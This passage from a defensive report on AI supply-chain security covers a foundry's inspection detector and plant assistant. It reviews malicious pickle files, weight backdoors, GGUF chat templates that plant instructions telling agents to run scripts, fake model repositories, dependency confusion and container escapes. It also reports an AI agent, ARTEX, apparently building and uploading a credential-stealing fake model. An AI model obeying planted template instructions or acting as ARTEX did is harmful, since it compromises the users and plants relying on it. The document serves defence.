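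One of the defences signed the weights but not the wrapper or the settings. This should not have affected the attack, yet its success rate for one model fell from 98 to 75 per cent. Arif and colleagues attribute such variation to formatting and to the way they measured the answers. The differences between the defences are therefore hard to interpret, although the main point doesn't depend on them.

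Another practical weakness is that the attack needs a secret key on the computer where the wrapper runs. An attacker who can put the key there already has some control over the installation. A simpler attack could do without the key, but would be easier to discover by reading the files.

Signing the wrapper and settings along with the weights would block anyone who changed them after the signing, but it would not help if the malicious developer was also the signer. It therefore makes sense for the foundry to run its acceptance test on the whole inspection system, including the program that turns boxes and confidences into a signal to the PLC, with the settings it will use in production. The foundry should repeat the test when someone changes those settings.

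A wrapper for the plant assistant could do subtler harm, such as listing one supplier's spare parts first. Arif and colleagues tried reordering recommendations and succeeded in only 17 per cent of answers, mainly because most of the test answers contained no list to reorder. Maintenance answers often contain lists, so the success rate could be higher in a plant.

### Where the foundry's model is loaded

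The foundry's detector goes through a loader several times before it reaches the production line. Each time, any code in the file gets whatever access that computer offers:

| Step | Computer | What the engineer or program loads | What malicious code could reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying the base model | Integrator's workstation | The download from the hub, with its configuration and any Python files | The engineer's passwords and files, perhaps including other customers' projects |
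| Fine-tuning | Workstation or rented cloud machine | The base model, then saved copies of the partly trained detector | The foundry's pictures, the cloud account and the new weights |
| Conversion | Workstation | The fine-tuned detector, often still a pickle file | The converted model, the build file and the registry password |
| Acceptance test | Integrator's or foundry's test computer | The converted detector | Test pictures and results |
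| Every start in production | Edge device | The converted detector | The camera, the connection to the PLC and anything else the container may use |

If the base model is a malicious pickle file, its code runs on the integrator's computers and probably never on the foundry's. Converting the model to ONNX removes the pickle instructions, so a scan of the finished container would not find them. The foundry therefore has to ask the integrator how it opened the original download.

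On the Siemens platform, the risk can be closer to the machinery because the Inference Server on the edge device opens any pickle or joblib files in a package. Malicious code in such a file would run on that device with the permissions of the model's process.

The plant assistant is exposed for longer than the detector if it keeps using Hugging Face's libraries in production. Its program may read the configuration file, the chat template and any permitted Python files each time it starts. A pinned local copy keeps out later changes by the uploader, but the program still needs a library version without known flaws, because the flaw in diffusers affected local copies too.

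For the detector, the integrator can remove much of the risk at the first step. The engineer can open the download in a temporary container with no passwords, internet access or other customers' files, and save the weights as safetensors. The engineer should then check the saved file from outside the container and delete the container and the original download. This protects the workstation from code in the download but doesn't remove a backdoor in the detector's weights.

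## What scans of public model hubs have found

Two studies from autumn 2026 seem to disagree widely about how likely a downloaded base model is to be malicious. One starts from a list of 16,977 Hugging Face models that a scanner flagged as unsafe. The other covers all of the site's public models, more than three million, and reports five malicious ones.

The two studies count different things. A *flagged model* is one that a scanner has marked as unsafe, whether or not it contains an attack. A *malicious model* is a file or repository that someone has shown to contain an attack.

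### Flagged models in public software

The longer list comes from Insights DB, where the security company Protect AI records the results of scanning Hugging Face. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar took all the models that the database listed as unsafe in January 2026. They searched for the models' names on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code, and used Hugging Face's records to find models fine-tuned from them. They also searched Spaces, the web applications that Hugging Face hosts.

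| Where the researchers looked | Flagged models found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub projects that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages from 111 projects |
| Models fine-tuned from a flagged one | 136 (0.8%) | 419 descendants with 22,963 downloads |
| Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

Nearly four-fifths of the flagged models did not appear in any of the public code the researchers searched. The one with the most mentions, 976, is a tiny model that Hugging Face made for automated software tests. A mention doesn't prove that a program loads the model. But the search missed programs that assemble a model's name while running, so the researchers consider their counts a likely lower bound.

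The 185 packages are the most relevant to a plant because most of them are container images. An integrator who builds on someone else's image could receive a flagged model without choosing it.

### One flagged model and its descendants

Nguyen and colleagues trace the spread of one model, distilbert-student, which classifies text as positive or negative and has been downloaded more than 655,000 times. Insights DB flags it because its pickle file could run code. The researchers found 594 mentions of it in 449 GitHub repositories, and 82 Spaces that use it. The 24 models fine-tuned from it have 11,925 downloads, more than half the total for all models descended from flagged ones.

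Five of the GitHub repositories publish container images. One belongs to activepieces, a tool for automating office tasks, whose Hugging Face plugin refers to the model. But the plugin file is written in TypeScript, which doesn't normally load pickle files, so the plugin probably calls a remote service to run the model. In that case, the pickle file would never be opened on the user's computer.

Only four of the 24 descendants have switched to safetensors. The rest kept the older pickle format, and the hub had not scanned most of them. Several of those it had scanned drew warnings about pickle. The descendants have probably inherited only the risky format, although Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original vulnerability may have spread with it. Saving a fine-tuned model writes a new pickle file, which would not normally copy a malicious instruction from the old one. A backdoor in the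 weights can pass to the descendant, because the descendant starts from those same weights.

### YOLO11 and visual inspection

YOLO11 has the most direct descendants of any flagged model, 100 of the 419. It is a detector from Ultralytics that the foundry's integrator might well choose. The study also reports more than 54,000 downloads, presumably of YOLO11 itself, since all 419 descendants together have fewer than half as many.

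The flag on YOLO11 may well be a false alarm, like those Qin and colleagues found on other YOLO detectors. Their finding doesn't show that YOLO11 is safe, but it makes the 100 descendants poor evidence of a spreading attack.

According to Nguyen and colleagues, the usual command for loading a YOLO model has no built-in protection against malicious pickle files, so it would still be dangerous for the foundry to open a tampered copy from another account.

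### How programs load flagged models

The researchers analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories, excluding test code, to see whether developers check these models before using them. They replaced each flagged model's name with a marker, turned the program into a graph of its instructions and data, and traced the marker through the graph. They then used a search algorithm to find the most frequent patterns in the graphs.

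The patterns fell into four groups. Some programs pass the name directly to a loading function, some first store it in a variable, and some first send it through a function of their own. The rest load the model only under some practical condition, such as whether a copy is already on the disk. None of the patterns included a hash comparison or any other check of where the model came from.

This is good evidence that such checks are rare, but some developers may still make them. The algorithm kept only the 50 most frequent patterns for each software library, so a careful developer's unusual program would not appear in the results.

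The researchers then looked at 554 places where a program loads a flagged model, and judged that the flagged problem could take effect in 553 of them. In 272 of these the loading function had no relevant protection, and in 261 the developer had left out a protective setting or turned it off. These figures probably overstate the danger. According to ThreatRoundup, PyTorch has used its restricted loader by default since version 2.6, so a developer with a recent version who leaves the setting out is still protected. The same is true of the 16 cases involving Keras, whose safe mode is normally on. But 48 of the programs explicitly set trust_remote_code to true, so a safe default would not protect them.

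### Why a flag is weak evidence of an attack

Nguyen and colleagues relied on the database's automatic labels, so nobody knows how many of the 16,977 models contain an attack. A rough calculation suggests that thousands of them could be false alarms. Protect AI had scanned 1.4 million repositories by April 2025. The calculation assumes that 9.3 per cent of these contained pickle-based files, as in Qin and colleagues' sample of popular models. It also assumes that the scanner flagged 4.9 per cent of the harmless ones, as Protect AI's open-source scanner ModelScan did in Qin and colleagues' test. At those rates, the scanner would flag about 6,400 repositories even if none contained an attack.

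Security researchers may have uploaded other flagged models as demonstrations. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that the security company JFrog flagged about 100 models in an earlier scan and said that other researchers may have uploaded some of them. About a fifth of the flagged models opened a reverse shell, which lets an outsider control the computer. Such models are dangerous to load whatever the uploader intended, but their number is weak evidence of how many criminals use the hub.

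The absence of a scanner warning is also weak evidence that a model is safe. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports that the hub's scanners passed two models with malicious code. Their makers had compressed the models in the 7z format instead of the usual ZIP. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes another file, which used an older format based on TAR archives. PyTorch could still open it, but the scanners failed to read it or skipped it. The hub's page showed "No issue" for some scanners and "Queued" for others.

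### The five malicious models in the Malspark scan

On 26 November 2026 the Malspark project scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports five malicious models from two accounts, all of them language models in GGUF, a format that a plant assistant might use.

Malspark's software checks two parts of a model. It searches the chat template for hidden instructions, and it looks for extra data at the end of a GGUF file. The file's header gives the position s where the weights begin, and for each array of weights its offset oᵢ and length ℓᵢ. The weights therefore end at

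s + max(oᵢ + ℓᵢ)

If a GGUF file is longer than its header indicates, the loader ignores the excess, and an attacker can store a complete program there. Checking for this requires only the header and the file's length, so a scan doesn't have to read all the data in the 226,310 GGUF repositories, which Faisal puts at 2.56 petabytes. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) counts 572,184 templates, including those of models in other formats. Malspark's software analysed the templates without running them.

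One account, Mir2k, uploaded two models on 22 and 24 November with a Windows program hidden after the weights. The program could steal passwords and give an attacker remote control. The models' templates were clean until 26 November, when the attacker replaced them with ones that made the models begin every answer with a command. If the user ran the command, it would unpack and start the hidden program. The same account had created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected soon.

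The other account, timdedid, published three identical models. When a user's message contained the words "What is", their template inserted a false instruction to download and run a script. The attack could work only if the model controlled an agent with permission to run commands. Questions to a maintenance assistant would often contain those words, but an assistant that can only display text could not run the script.

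Researchers had already demonstrated poisoned templates and hidden programs separately, but Düzgün found no earlier report of an attacker combining the two and activating the template later. Because of the delay, a copy pinned before 26 November would have kept the clean template but still contained the hidden program.

### How both counts can be right

The large count includes models that are merely able to run code, while the small one includes only models with two particular kinds of attack. Digregorio and colleagues' scan with RE-MOAT, described above, gives a third figure.

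| Study | What the researchers checked | Result | What they could not establish or detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* | Where the names of flagged models appear | 3,757 of 16,977 appear in public code | Whether the files contain attacks, or whether anyone was harmed |
| Düzgün | Chat templates and data after the weights | 5 malicious models in 3,273,389 repositories | Code in pickle or Python files, and altered weights |
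| Digregorio and colleagues | Unusual system calls during loading | 23 malicious files among 77,974 | Attacks that start after loading, and altered weights |

The Malspark result is equivalent to about one malicious model per 650,000 repositories, but this is a poor estimate of the risk. Among GGUF repositories alone, the rate is about one in 45,000. RE-MOAT's rate is about one in 3,400 files. None of these rates measures the risk to an integrator who uses a well-known publisher's official model. That risk is probably lower than the risk to someone who tries an "uncensored" model from a new account.

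Five is also an incomplete count of the malicious models on the hub that day. Malspark's two checks would miss a repository whose attack was in an ordinary Python file, and attackers had been uploading such repositories that autumn.

### Fake versions of known models

Many of these uploads imitate a model that people already trust. In September 2026 someone began publishing what looked like small test versions of Qwen2, a family of language models. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts. The attacker wanted servers with graphics chips to mine cryptocurrency. The malicious code ran if the user had turned on trust_remote_code, and some versions also opened a reverse shell.

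The most popular fake contained no working model, only a script that installed the mining program. The hub's scanners from Protect AI and JFrog looked for known malware and dangerous file formats but missed it. Hugging Face and the Chinese hub ModelScope removed the first group of accounts after complaints, but 19 new repositories appeared within days. A later version included a script that could break out of a container and take over the server running it, so an integrator cannot assume that a container alone will protect the machine.

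On 24 November JFrog found a fake Llama model that an AI agent called ARTEX had apparently built. According to ThreatRoundup, the agent tested the model on itself 14 seconds after uploading it, and the code published the agent's own passwords. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a fake Mistral model with no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it. A pickle scanner has nothing to examine in such a repository, because all the malicious code is in ordinary Python files.

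Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day, and JFrog found no sign of a victim. The attack was clumsy, but an agent can repeat it under other names with little effort. The attack sent stolen data to a repository on Hugging Face, so a firewall that allowed connections to the hub would have let the data through unless it blocked uploads.

A copied description can be enough to make a fake model convincing. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that removes personal information from text. An account called Open-OSS soon offered a model with the same name and, The Hacker News (2026) reports, copied the original's description word for word. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes how a file in the repository downloaded a password-stealing program onto Windows computers. The fake was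 among Hugging Face's most popular repositories by the time the site removed it.

The repository's script fetched the password stealer through a public text-sharing website, so the attacker could replace the malware without changing anything on Hugging Face, according to The CyberSec Guru's *Malicious “OpenAI Privacy Filter” Hits #1 on Hugging Face*. Even if an engineer had pinned the repository to one revision, the same script could have fetched different malware each time it ran.

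An attacker may also be able to take over a model's original name. A model's address on the hub consists of an account name and a model name. If the owner deletes the account and the hub lets someone else register the account name, the new owner can create a model at the old address. Programs that still request that address will then receive the new owner's files. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warned about this in 2025. Pinning helps because the pinned revision will not exist in the new repository, so the download will fail instead of delivering the new owner's files.

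### Why downloads are not infections

The fake Privacy Filter received 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. The CyberSec Guru reports that researchers think the attacker used bots to inflate both numbers and make the project look trustworthy. If they are right, most of those downloads harmed no one, and integrators can't rely on popularity as a sign of safety.

Even genuine downloads are weak evidence of infection. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so one server that fetches a model at every start can add hundreds to the total. The five Malspark models had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, and the two from Mir2k accounted for 1,946 of them. Anyone who downloaded those two before 26 November received the hidden program but not the template that asked the user to start it. Later users could be infected only if they ran the command on a Windows computer. The "2400+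 Victims" in the title of Düzgün's article is therefore an overstatement, as the article's text makes clear.

The fake Qwen2 models offer better evidence of actual harm. Antipov reports that Pluto Security estimated the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000 in cryptocurrency, and saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same time. They stopped after about six minutes, perhaps because an administrator noticed. The most popular of the fake models had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, though again this is not a count of infected servers.

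A download count can also understate how widely a model has spread. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found on 29 November that Hugging Face had disabled all five Malspark models, but an identical copy of one file, with 173 downloads, was still available from Ollama, another site for language models. Public counts also miss copies on private servers, so a single download by an integrator could end up in forty plants.

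### What a hub scan cannot see

None of these scans could find a backdoor that exists only in a model's weights. The "backdoor" category in Insights DB covers hidden changes to a model's structure, and it included none of the 289 flagged models in the code that Nguyen and colleagues analysed most closely. If a backdoor in the weights made a crack detector ignore cracks beside a chalk mark, but the model's structure was normal, it would also pass Malspark's checks and RE-MOAT.

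Public scans also leave out private repositories and much of what happens on other hubs. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) extended the study of code that runs during loading to ModelScope and OpenCSG. Nguyen and colleagues report that it found unsafe formats remain common although safer ones exist. Scans of uploaded models don't show whether the hub itself is secure, which became a practical concern after the July 2026 break-in that Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) describes.

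For this subject, the largest gap in these scans is industrial use. The foundry's integrator does not publish its inspection program on GitHub, and the foundry has no reason to upload its detector to Hugging Face. Even if it did, the researchers could connect the detector to YOLO11 only if the uploader had declared YOLO11 as the base model. The count of 100 known descendants is therefore almost useless for estimating how many factories use the model. An integrator could search its own code and container images for the names on the flagged list, but the search would miss a detector renamed after fine-tuning unless the integrator had recorded which download it came from.

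## How large and how exposed the package and container layers are

Use of the ordinary software around a particular detector is easier to measure than use of the detector itself, because integrators everywhere build on the same public packages and container images. Public data can't show how many factories use the detector.

Nearly every popular public container image contains software with known flaws, although an inspection program never uses most of it. A malicious package is a bigger worry because it can run even if the inspection program never uses it. If a build file has no lockfile, every build is another chance to install one.

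### How five requests become sixteen packages

Suppose one line in the foundry's build file asks for five packages. In versions from 2025, they had these requirements:

| Requested package | Use at the foundry | Packages it brings in |
|---|---|---|
| NumPy | Handles arrays of numbers | None |
| OpenCV (the version without windows) | Reads and resizes the pictures | NumPy |
| ONNX Runtime | Runs the detector | NumPy, coloredlogs, humanfriendly, flatbuffers, packaging, protobuf, SymPy, mpmath |
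| Requests | Sends results to the quality system | certifi, charset-normalizer, idna, urllib3 |
| PyModbus | Signals the PLC | None |

pip installs NumPy only once, so the engineer ends up with sixteen packages. One of the eleven extra packages, coloredlogs, adds colour to log messages, and another, SymPy, does algebra with symbols. The detector needs neither to find a crack, but ONNX Runtime lists both as requirements. SymPy in turn needs mpmath, a package for high-precision arithmetic.

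An environment can hold only one version of each package, so pip has to find a set of versions that meets every package's requirements. If the newest NumPy is 2.4 but OpenCV requires a version below 2.3, pip may try 2.4 first, find the conflict when it reads OpenCV's requirements, and go back to 2.2. With dozens of packages, it may have to try many combinations.

Sixteen packages is close to the minimum for a program like this. Adding the Ultralytics library used to train the detector would raise the total to about fifty on a Linux PC, partly because it requires PyTorch, which brings in more than a dozen packages of Nvidia libraries. Dependencies grow even faster in JavaScript, where *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) reports a median of 11 direct and 150 transitive dependencies in GitHub projects, not counting development tools.

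The base image adds its own Linux packages. Kapelinski, Machado and Kreutz (2026), in *Vulnerabilities, Secrets and Misconfiguration in the Highest-Exposure Docker Hub Images*, scanned 52,895 images from Docker Hub, a large public registry. They chose the images with the most downloads, including downloads of images built on them. The median image had 205 software components, so a few hundred is realistic for a finished container.

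### When a package's code runs

When pip installs a package from a source distribution rather than a ready-built wheel, it runs build code written by the package's author. pip may have to run some of that code to find out what the package requires, so code from a version that pip then rejects can still run on the integrator's machine.

Pip is more likely to use source distributions when installing packages for edge devices, many of which have ARM processors. If a package's maintainers publish wheels only for Intel and AMD processors, pip falls back on the source distribution. The engineer can tell pip to accept only wheels, so that the build stops if no suitable wheel is available.

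A wheel can also contain code that runs without an import. Each time Python starts, it reads small path files in its package folder and executes certain lines in them. If an attacker took over mpmath and added such a file, the attacker's code would run whenever the foundry's container started Python, even though the detector does no algebra. Reviewing the inspection program's imports would not reveal that code.

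### Why the same build file gives different images

SymPy accepts any mpmath version from 1.1 up to, but not including, 1.4. If mpmath's maintainers release a new version in that range, an image built afterwards can contain it even though the integrator changed nothing. Pinning the five requested packages would not prevent this, because the other eleven could still change.

The base image's tag may also now point to a different image, and the Linux package manager may offer newer versions. The processor matters too, because pip selects different files for ARM and Intel machines. Pip's own version can also make a difference. Engineers sometimes use a constraints file to limit which versions pip may choose. According to the *Announcement* (2026) of pip 26.2 by PyPA, the group that maintains pip, these files no longer apply to the separate environments in which pip builds source distributions.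 Engineers who relied on them to fix the versions of build tools now have to use a different setting.

Old build files often stop working. In *ML in a Box*, Jebari, Ksontini and colleagues (2026) tried to build images from 1,803 build files in public machine-learning projects, and 59 per cent failed. They don't break the failures down by cause, and some may have come from missing files rather than changed packages. Still, a foundry that keeps only the build file can't count on recreating its image later, so it should keep the image itself.

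The order of lines in the build file also affects how often new packages get in. When a copied file changes, the build tool repeats that step and everything after it. Jebari and colleagues estimated that in containers for running models, such a change typically makes the tool repeat about 71 per cent of the work. If the foundry's engineer copies the settings file before the install line, changing the confidence threshold there makes pip choose all the packages again. Copying the file after the install line avoids this, but the old packages stay until somebody deliberately updates them.

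Version ranges can also let in old flaws. *PyPitfall* (2025) examined 378,573 packages on PyPI and found that 4,655 (1.2 per cent) require a version of another package that has a known vulnerability, while 141,044 (37 per cent) permit one. In the larger group, pip will often install a fixed version, because it normally takes the newest one that fits the range. The 4,655 are harder to deal with, because an engineer can't install them as published without also installing the vulnerable version.

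### How a public package can replace a private one

The name clash that Siemens warns about can happen because pip doesn't give a private index priority over PyPI. It gathers the versions from both and normally installs the highest compatible one. Suppose the integrator keeps its camera code in a private package called line-camera, version 1.4. A stranger who learns the name can publish a line-camera 9.0 on PyPI, and the integrator's next build may install it, an attack called *dependency confusion*.

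In December 2022, someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to PyPI. PyTorch's preliminary builds needed a package of the same name from PyTorch's own index. For several days, people who used pip to install those builds on Linux got the malicious package instead, which copied files from their computers and sent them to the attacker.

Siemens' advice to pin the version helps, but the stranger could also publish a version 1.4. A lockfile with hashes is stronger because pip would reject the stranger's file whatever its version number, though the engineer still has to create the lockfile from the right package. Siemens' alternative, using only a private index, avoids the problem if that index also holds approved copies of the public packages.

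### The size of a complete AI stack

Cesarano and Monperrus, at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, tried to count everything a company might use to run AI, from collecting data to monitoring the finished system. For each role in that process, they chose at least one open-source project that companies are known to use in production. The 48 projects they chose declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which resolve to the 11,508 packages mentioned earlier.

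The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages add another 309 million, for a total of about 392 million. The company chose the projects but not the packages, which contain nearly four times as much code. More than half of the projects' own code (51 million lines) belongs to shared infrastructure, such as the software that manages containers.

Cesarano and Monperrus's count leaves out the transitive dependencies of C and C++ components, which is a considerable gap because much of the fast code in AI is written in those languages. It also leaves out GPU drivers and anything else that a program needs only while running and doesn't declare.

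The count is still far too high for the foundry's container. The edge device doesn't crawl the web, train models or manage a cluster of servers, so it needs only a small part of the stack. But the foundry depends on much of the rest indirectly, because its suppliers use similar software. The hijacked LiteLLM release of early 2026 came through a supplier's build system.

### What images contain and how much of it is used

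Among the images that Jebari and colleagues managed to build, those for running a trained model had a median size of 1.72 gigabytes, against 17.25 gigabytes for training images. The base image accounted for only about 16 per cent of the size of the images for running a model. An integrator who wants a smaller image should therefore look first at the packages it adds, for instance by leaving out GPU libraries on a device that has no GPU.

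Jebari and colleagues also recommend keeping model weights out of the image, which saves space and avoids rebuilds. The foundry's detector is small, so these benefits probably don't justify losing the protection of the image's digest. A program that fetches large weights at startup should check their hash before loading them.

In *Machine Learning Systems are Bloated and Vulnerable*, Zhang, Ahmed and colleagues (2022) examined 15 containers with TensorFlow or PyTorch. They ran a task in each container, recorded which files it opened, and deleted the rest. Between 36 and 80 per cent of each container's size was unnecessary for its task. In three containers they tested further, accuracy stayed the same and speed hardly changed.

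Several containers included cuDNN, a 1.55-gigabyte Nvidia library, but the task opened little more than a single 155-kilobyte file from it. The method understates the amount of unused code because it keeps the whole of any file that the task opens. It could also delete code that the program needs only in an emergency, such as when a camera breaks, so an integrator would have to test rare events as well.

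The deleted files contained 66 to 99 per cent of the known vulnerabilities. Deleting them from a container that classified images with TensorFlow reduced its vulnerabilities from 887 to 8. These containers date from 2020 to 2022, so the absolute numbers are out of date, but the reason for the drop probably still applies. Most of the reported flaws were in general Linux packages. AI libraries took up most of the space but had few reported flaws, though Zhang and colleagues point out that this may mean only that fewer people have looked for them.

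### Known vulnerabilities and the age of images

Kapelinski and colleagues provide newer figures, but for popular container images in general, not AI images specifically. They found at least one known vulnerability in 96.3 per cent of images and a critical one in 93.4 per cent. The number of downloads had practically no correlation with the number of vulnerabilities.

Age mattered more. Images updated within the past year had a median of 414 reported vulnerabilities, compared with 1,085 for older ones. The counts add up reports from three scanners, so one flaw can count up to three times. *Docker under Siege* (2025) also summarises earlier research in which about 70 per cent of derived images used an outdated parent image, with a median lag of more than five months.

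A plant can't treat one scanner's report as a complete list of vulnerabilities. Only 2.7 per cent of the distinct vulnerabilities appeared in all three scanners' results, and 67 per cent appeared in just one scanner's. Some of this difference may arise because the scanners' databases list the same flaw under different names. One scanner, Trivy, also failed on about a fifth of the images, mostly because copies running in parallel blocked one another. Kapelinski and colleagues recommend using at least two scanners with different databases.

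TruffleHog, a scanner that looks for forgotten passwords and other secrets, reported possible secrets in 77 per cent of images, but when the researchers checked 1,100 of its reports by hand, only three looked like real credentials. An integrator should have someone review such reports before blocking a release.

### Old images with the XZ backdoor

Most of these vulnerabilities are accidental, but some public images contain a deliberate backdoor. In March 2024 the maintainers of several Linux distributions learned that someone had hidden a backdoor in the code of XZ Utils, a widely used set of compression tools. Debian and other distributions had already included the backdoor in some packages.

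More than a year later, Binarly's *Persistent Risk* (2025) reported over 35 images on Docker Hub that still contained the backdoor. Twelve were Debian images from March 2024, and the others were built on them. Eight came from one account that packages OpenCV, the image-processing library in the foundry's example, and two of those eight had the account's latest tags. Binarly asked Debian's maintainers to remove the twelve images, but the maintainers left them online. Binarly agreed that people should use current images but considers it too risky to leave the old ones available.

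The risk to a foundry that used one of these images would be fairly low. The backdoor works only if the container runs an SSH server (a program for remote logins) and someone with the attacker's secret key can reach that server over the network. Inspection containers rarely need an SSH server.

Binarly's count is certainly incomplete, because the company looked only at Debian-based images, chose the repositories partly through web searches, and did not check for other images built on the ones it found. The case also shows a drawback of pinning. An engineer who pinned one of these base images by digest in March 2024 would get the backdoor in every later build, and the hash would match each time.

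### Vulnerabilities that are present and vulnerabilities that are reachable

A vulnerability is *present* if the image contains the flawed version of a package. It is *reachable* if the program can get to the flawed function through some chain of calls:

main program → function 1 → function 2 → … → flawed function

To exploit the flaw, an attacker usually also has to influence the data that reaches that function. Suppose OpenCV has a flaw in the code that opens damaged picture files. If the foundry's program used that code, the flaw would be reachable, but an attacker would still have to get a specially made file into the camera feed. The same flaw would be much more dangerous in an assistant that reads documents from suppliers.

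A container's vulnerability count can be misleading. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 462 of the TensorFlow container's 887 vulnerabilities belonged to linux-libc-dev, a package that holds descriptions of the Linux kernel for use when compiling programs. A container doesn't run its own kernel, so exposure to kernel flaws depends on the edge device's operating system, not on this package. Deleting the package would more than halve the count without making the device any safer from those flaws.

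A scan can also miss reachable flaws because Python wheels often include their own copies of C libraries, which don't appear in the list of Python packages. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (2026) traced calls from Python into such libraries and found 39 packages that could reach a vulnerable function in their bundled copies. Whether a particular application reaches the vulnerable function depends on which parts of the package it uses.

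Reachability helps an integrator decide which accidental flaws to fix first, but it does not help against a malicious package, which can run code during installation or when Python starts. Deleting unused packages is therefore worthwhile even if none has a known vulnerability.

### What a container shares with its host

A container is a set of ordinary processes that the host's Linux kernel isolates from the host's other processes. The kernel gives them their own view of files, processes and network connections, and can limit their memory and processor time. All containers on a host share its kernel, whereas a virtual machine has its own. A flaw in the kernel, or in the software that starts the containers, can let a program escape from its container. *A Systematic Mapping Study on Risks and Vulnerabilities in Software Containers* (2025) cites earlier work that counts such escapes among the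 most common container vulnerabilities.

The container can also use whatever the integrator gives it, such as a folder on the host, the camera or the connection to the PLC, so malicious code can do harm without escaping the container. Many images increase the risk by running programs as root, the most powerful user. In Kapelinski and colleagues' scan, 79 per cent of images did not set up a dedicated user with fewer rights.

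Graphics chips (GPUs) add another shared part. A container normally can't use the GPU until software on the host connects it to the chip and the driver. For Nvidia chips this software is the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which needs extensive rights on the host. In September 2024 Nvidia released a fix for a flaw, found by the security company Wiz, that let a specially made image access the host's files. The fix was incomplete, and Nvidia issued another in February 2025. In July 2025 Wiz described a different flaw in the toolkit that also let a malicious container take over the host.

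The toolkit that contains these flaws is not part of the image, so scanning or rebuilding the foundry's container would neither find nor fix them. Someone has to update the edge device itself, and the contract may not specify whether that is the integrator, the platform's supplier or the foundry. An attacker also needs no network access to the device, because the malicious code arrives in an image that the plant has approved. An escape does the most damage on a device that runs several suppliers' applications, since it gives one supplier's container access to all the others.

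In August 2025 Wiz described a different kind of problem in Triton, Nvidia's server for running models, which an integrator might use to let several cameras share one GPU. A chain of flaws let anyone who could reach the server over the network take control of it without a password. An attacker could then steal the models or change their answers. Triton usually runs inside a container, so here the integrator does have to rebuild the image with a fixed version. Until then, a firewall that lets only the cameras' computers reach the server reduces the risk, but it doesn't help if one of those computers is infected.

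### Which problems developers meet and how they fix them

Scans of image contents don't show what causes trouble in practice. Nguyen, Le and Babar collected about 2.2 million discussions from GitHub and Hugging Face for *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026, first published in December 2025). They trained a language model to pick out the discussions about security. The model selected nearly all of the 312,868 discussions in the final collection, and the researchers then read and classified a sample of 753.

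About 24 per cent of the sample concerned the security of dependencies. Developers most often reported outdated packages with known vulnerabilities. Others had doubts about code from a personal repository, or found a package that their antivirus program identified as a trojan. They usually upgraded, removed or replaced the package. Some adopted a tool such as Poetry to manage versions and lockfiles, and some added hash or signature checks to their installation scripts.

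An even larger share, 35 per cent, concerned incompatible parts, such as a library that crashed with a certain file type. The researchers count these as security issues because a crash makes a system unavailable. That definition is broad but reasonable for a production line. Incompatibility may also help explain why outdated packages are so common. An integrator whose detector finally works with one combination of driver, GPU library and Python packages has good reason not to change it, even when an upgrade would remove a known flaw.

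Only 320 of the 312,868 discussions mentioned an entry in the public register of vulnerabilities. Many of the others did not describe a flaw that belonged there, and the language model made some mistakes. But an integrator who watches only the register will probably learn of some problems late, or not at all. The study does not cover proprietary industrial software, whose users may have different problems.

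### How many projects pin and check their packages

The available figures on pinning come from quite different groups, none of them industrial:

| Source | Projects examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) | 380 research repositories | 37.6% list their dependencies, 21.6% limit the versions |
| *The Design Space of Lockfiles Across Package Managers* (2025) | 314 Python projects that use Poetry | 83.8% have a lockfile |
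| *Scanning the Harness* (2026) | 1,063 coding-agent setups that connect to outside tools | 24.5% request at least one package without a fixed version |

Much of the difference seems to come from the tools. Poetry creates a lockfile automatically, so its users have one unless they leave it out. Researchers who list packages by hand often don't mention versions, and even the 21.6 per cent who do may have given ranges that allow later changes. The figure for coding agents is relevant to a plant assistant that calls outside tools, because an unpinned tool can change even if the assistant doesn't.

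No published survey seems to show how many AI projects check hashes. According to PyPA's *Secure installs*, pip's hash-checking mode requires a locally stored hash for every package, including transitive dependencies. A hash sent by the index with the file doesn't count, since an attacker who replaced the file could also replace the hash. At the foundry, the engineer would need hashes for all sixteen packages, and often several for each, because a package has different files for different processors.

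Recording package hashes is tedious without a tool. In PyPA's *How pip users think about security*, one user who had tried it called it too tiresome, especially for dependencies. PyPA's *Announcement* of pip 26.1 describes experimental support for a standard lockfile format, which should make the task easier. The release also lets engineers set pip to ignore packages uploaded in the last few days, which gives others time to discover a malicious package before an engineer records its hash. bernat.tech's *Defense in Depth*, a guide by a maintainer of several Python packaging tools, suggests a similar delay of seven days for organisations that run their own copy of the index.

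## What happened when trusted suppliers were compromised

Checking names carefully helps an engineer avoid most fake models and packages, but it doesn't help when an attacker takes over a supplier whose software the engineer already uses. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), most malware on PyPI arrives among the 700 to 800 new projects created each day, but in March 2026 attackers inserted it into two packages that already had many users.

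Six incidents between December 2022 and November 2026 involved widely used AI software or the model hub Hugging Face. In five of them, the attackers tampered with packages or container images, and their code copied passwords and files or mined cryptocurrency. None of those five is known to have altered a model's weights. It is harder to judge whether the sixth, a break-in at Hugging Face, did.

### torchtriton and Ultralytics

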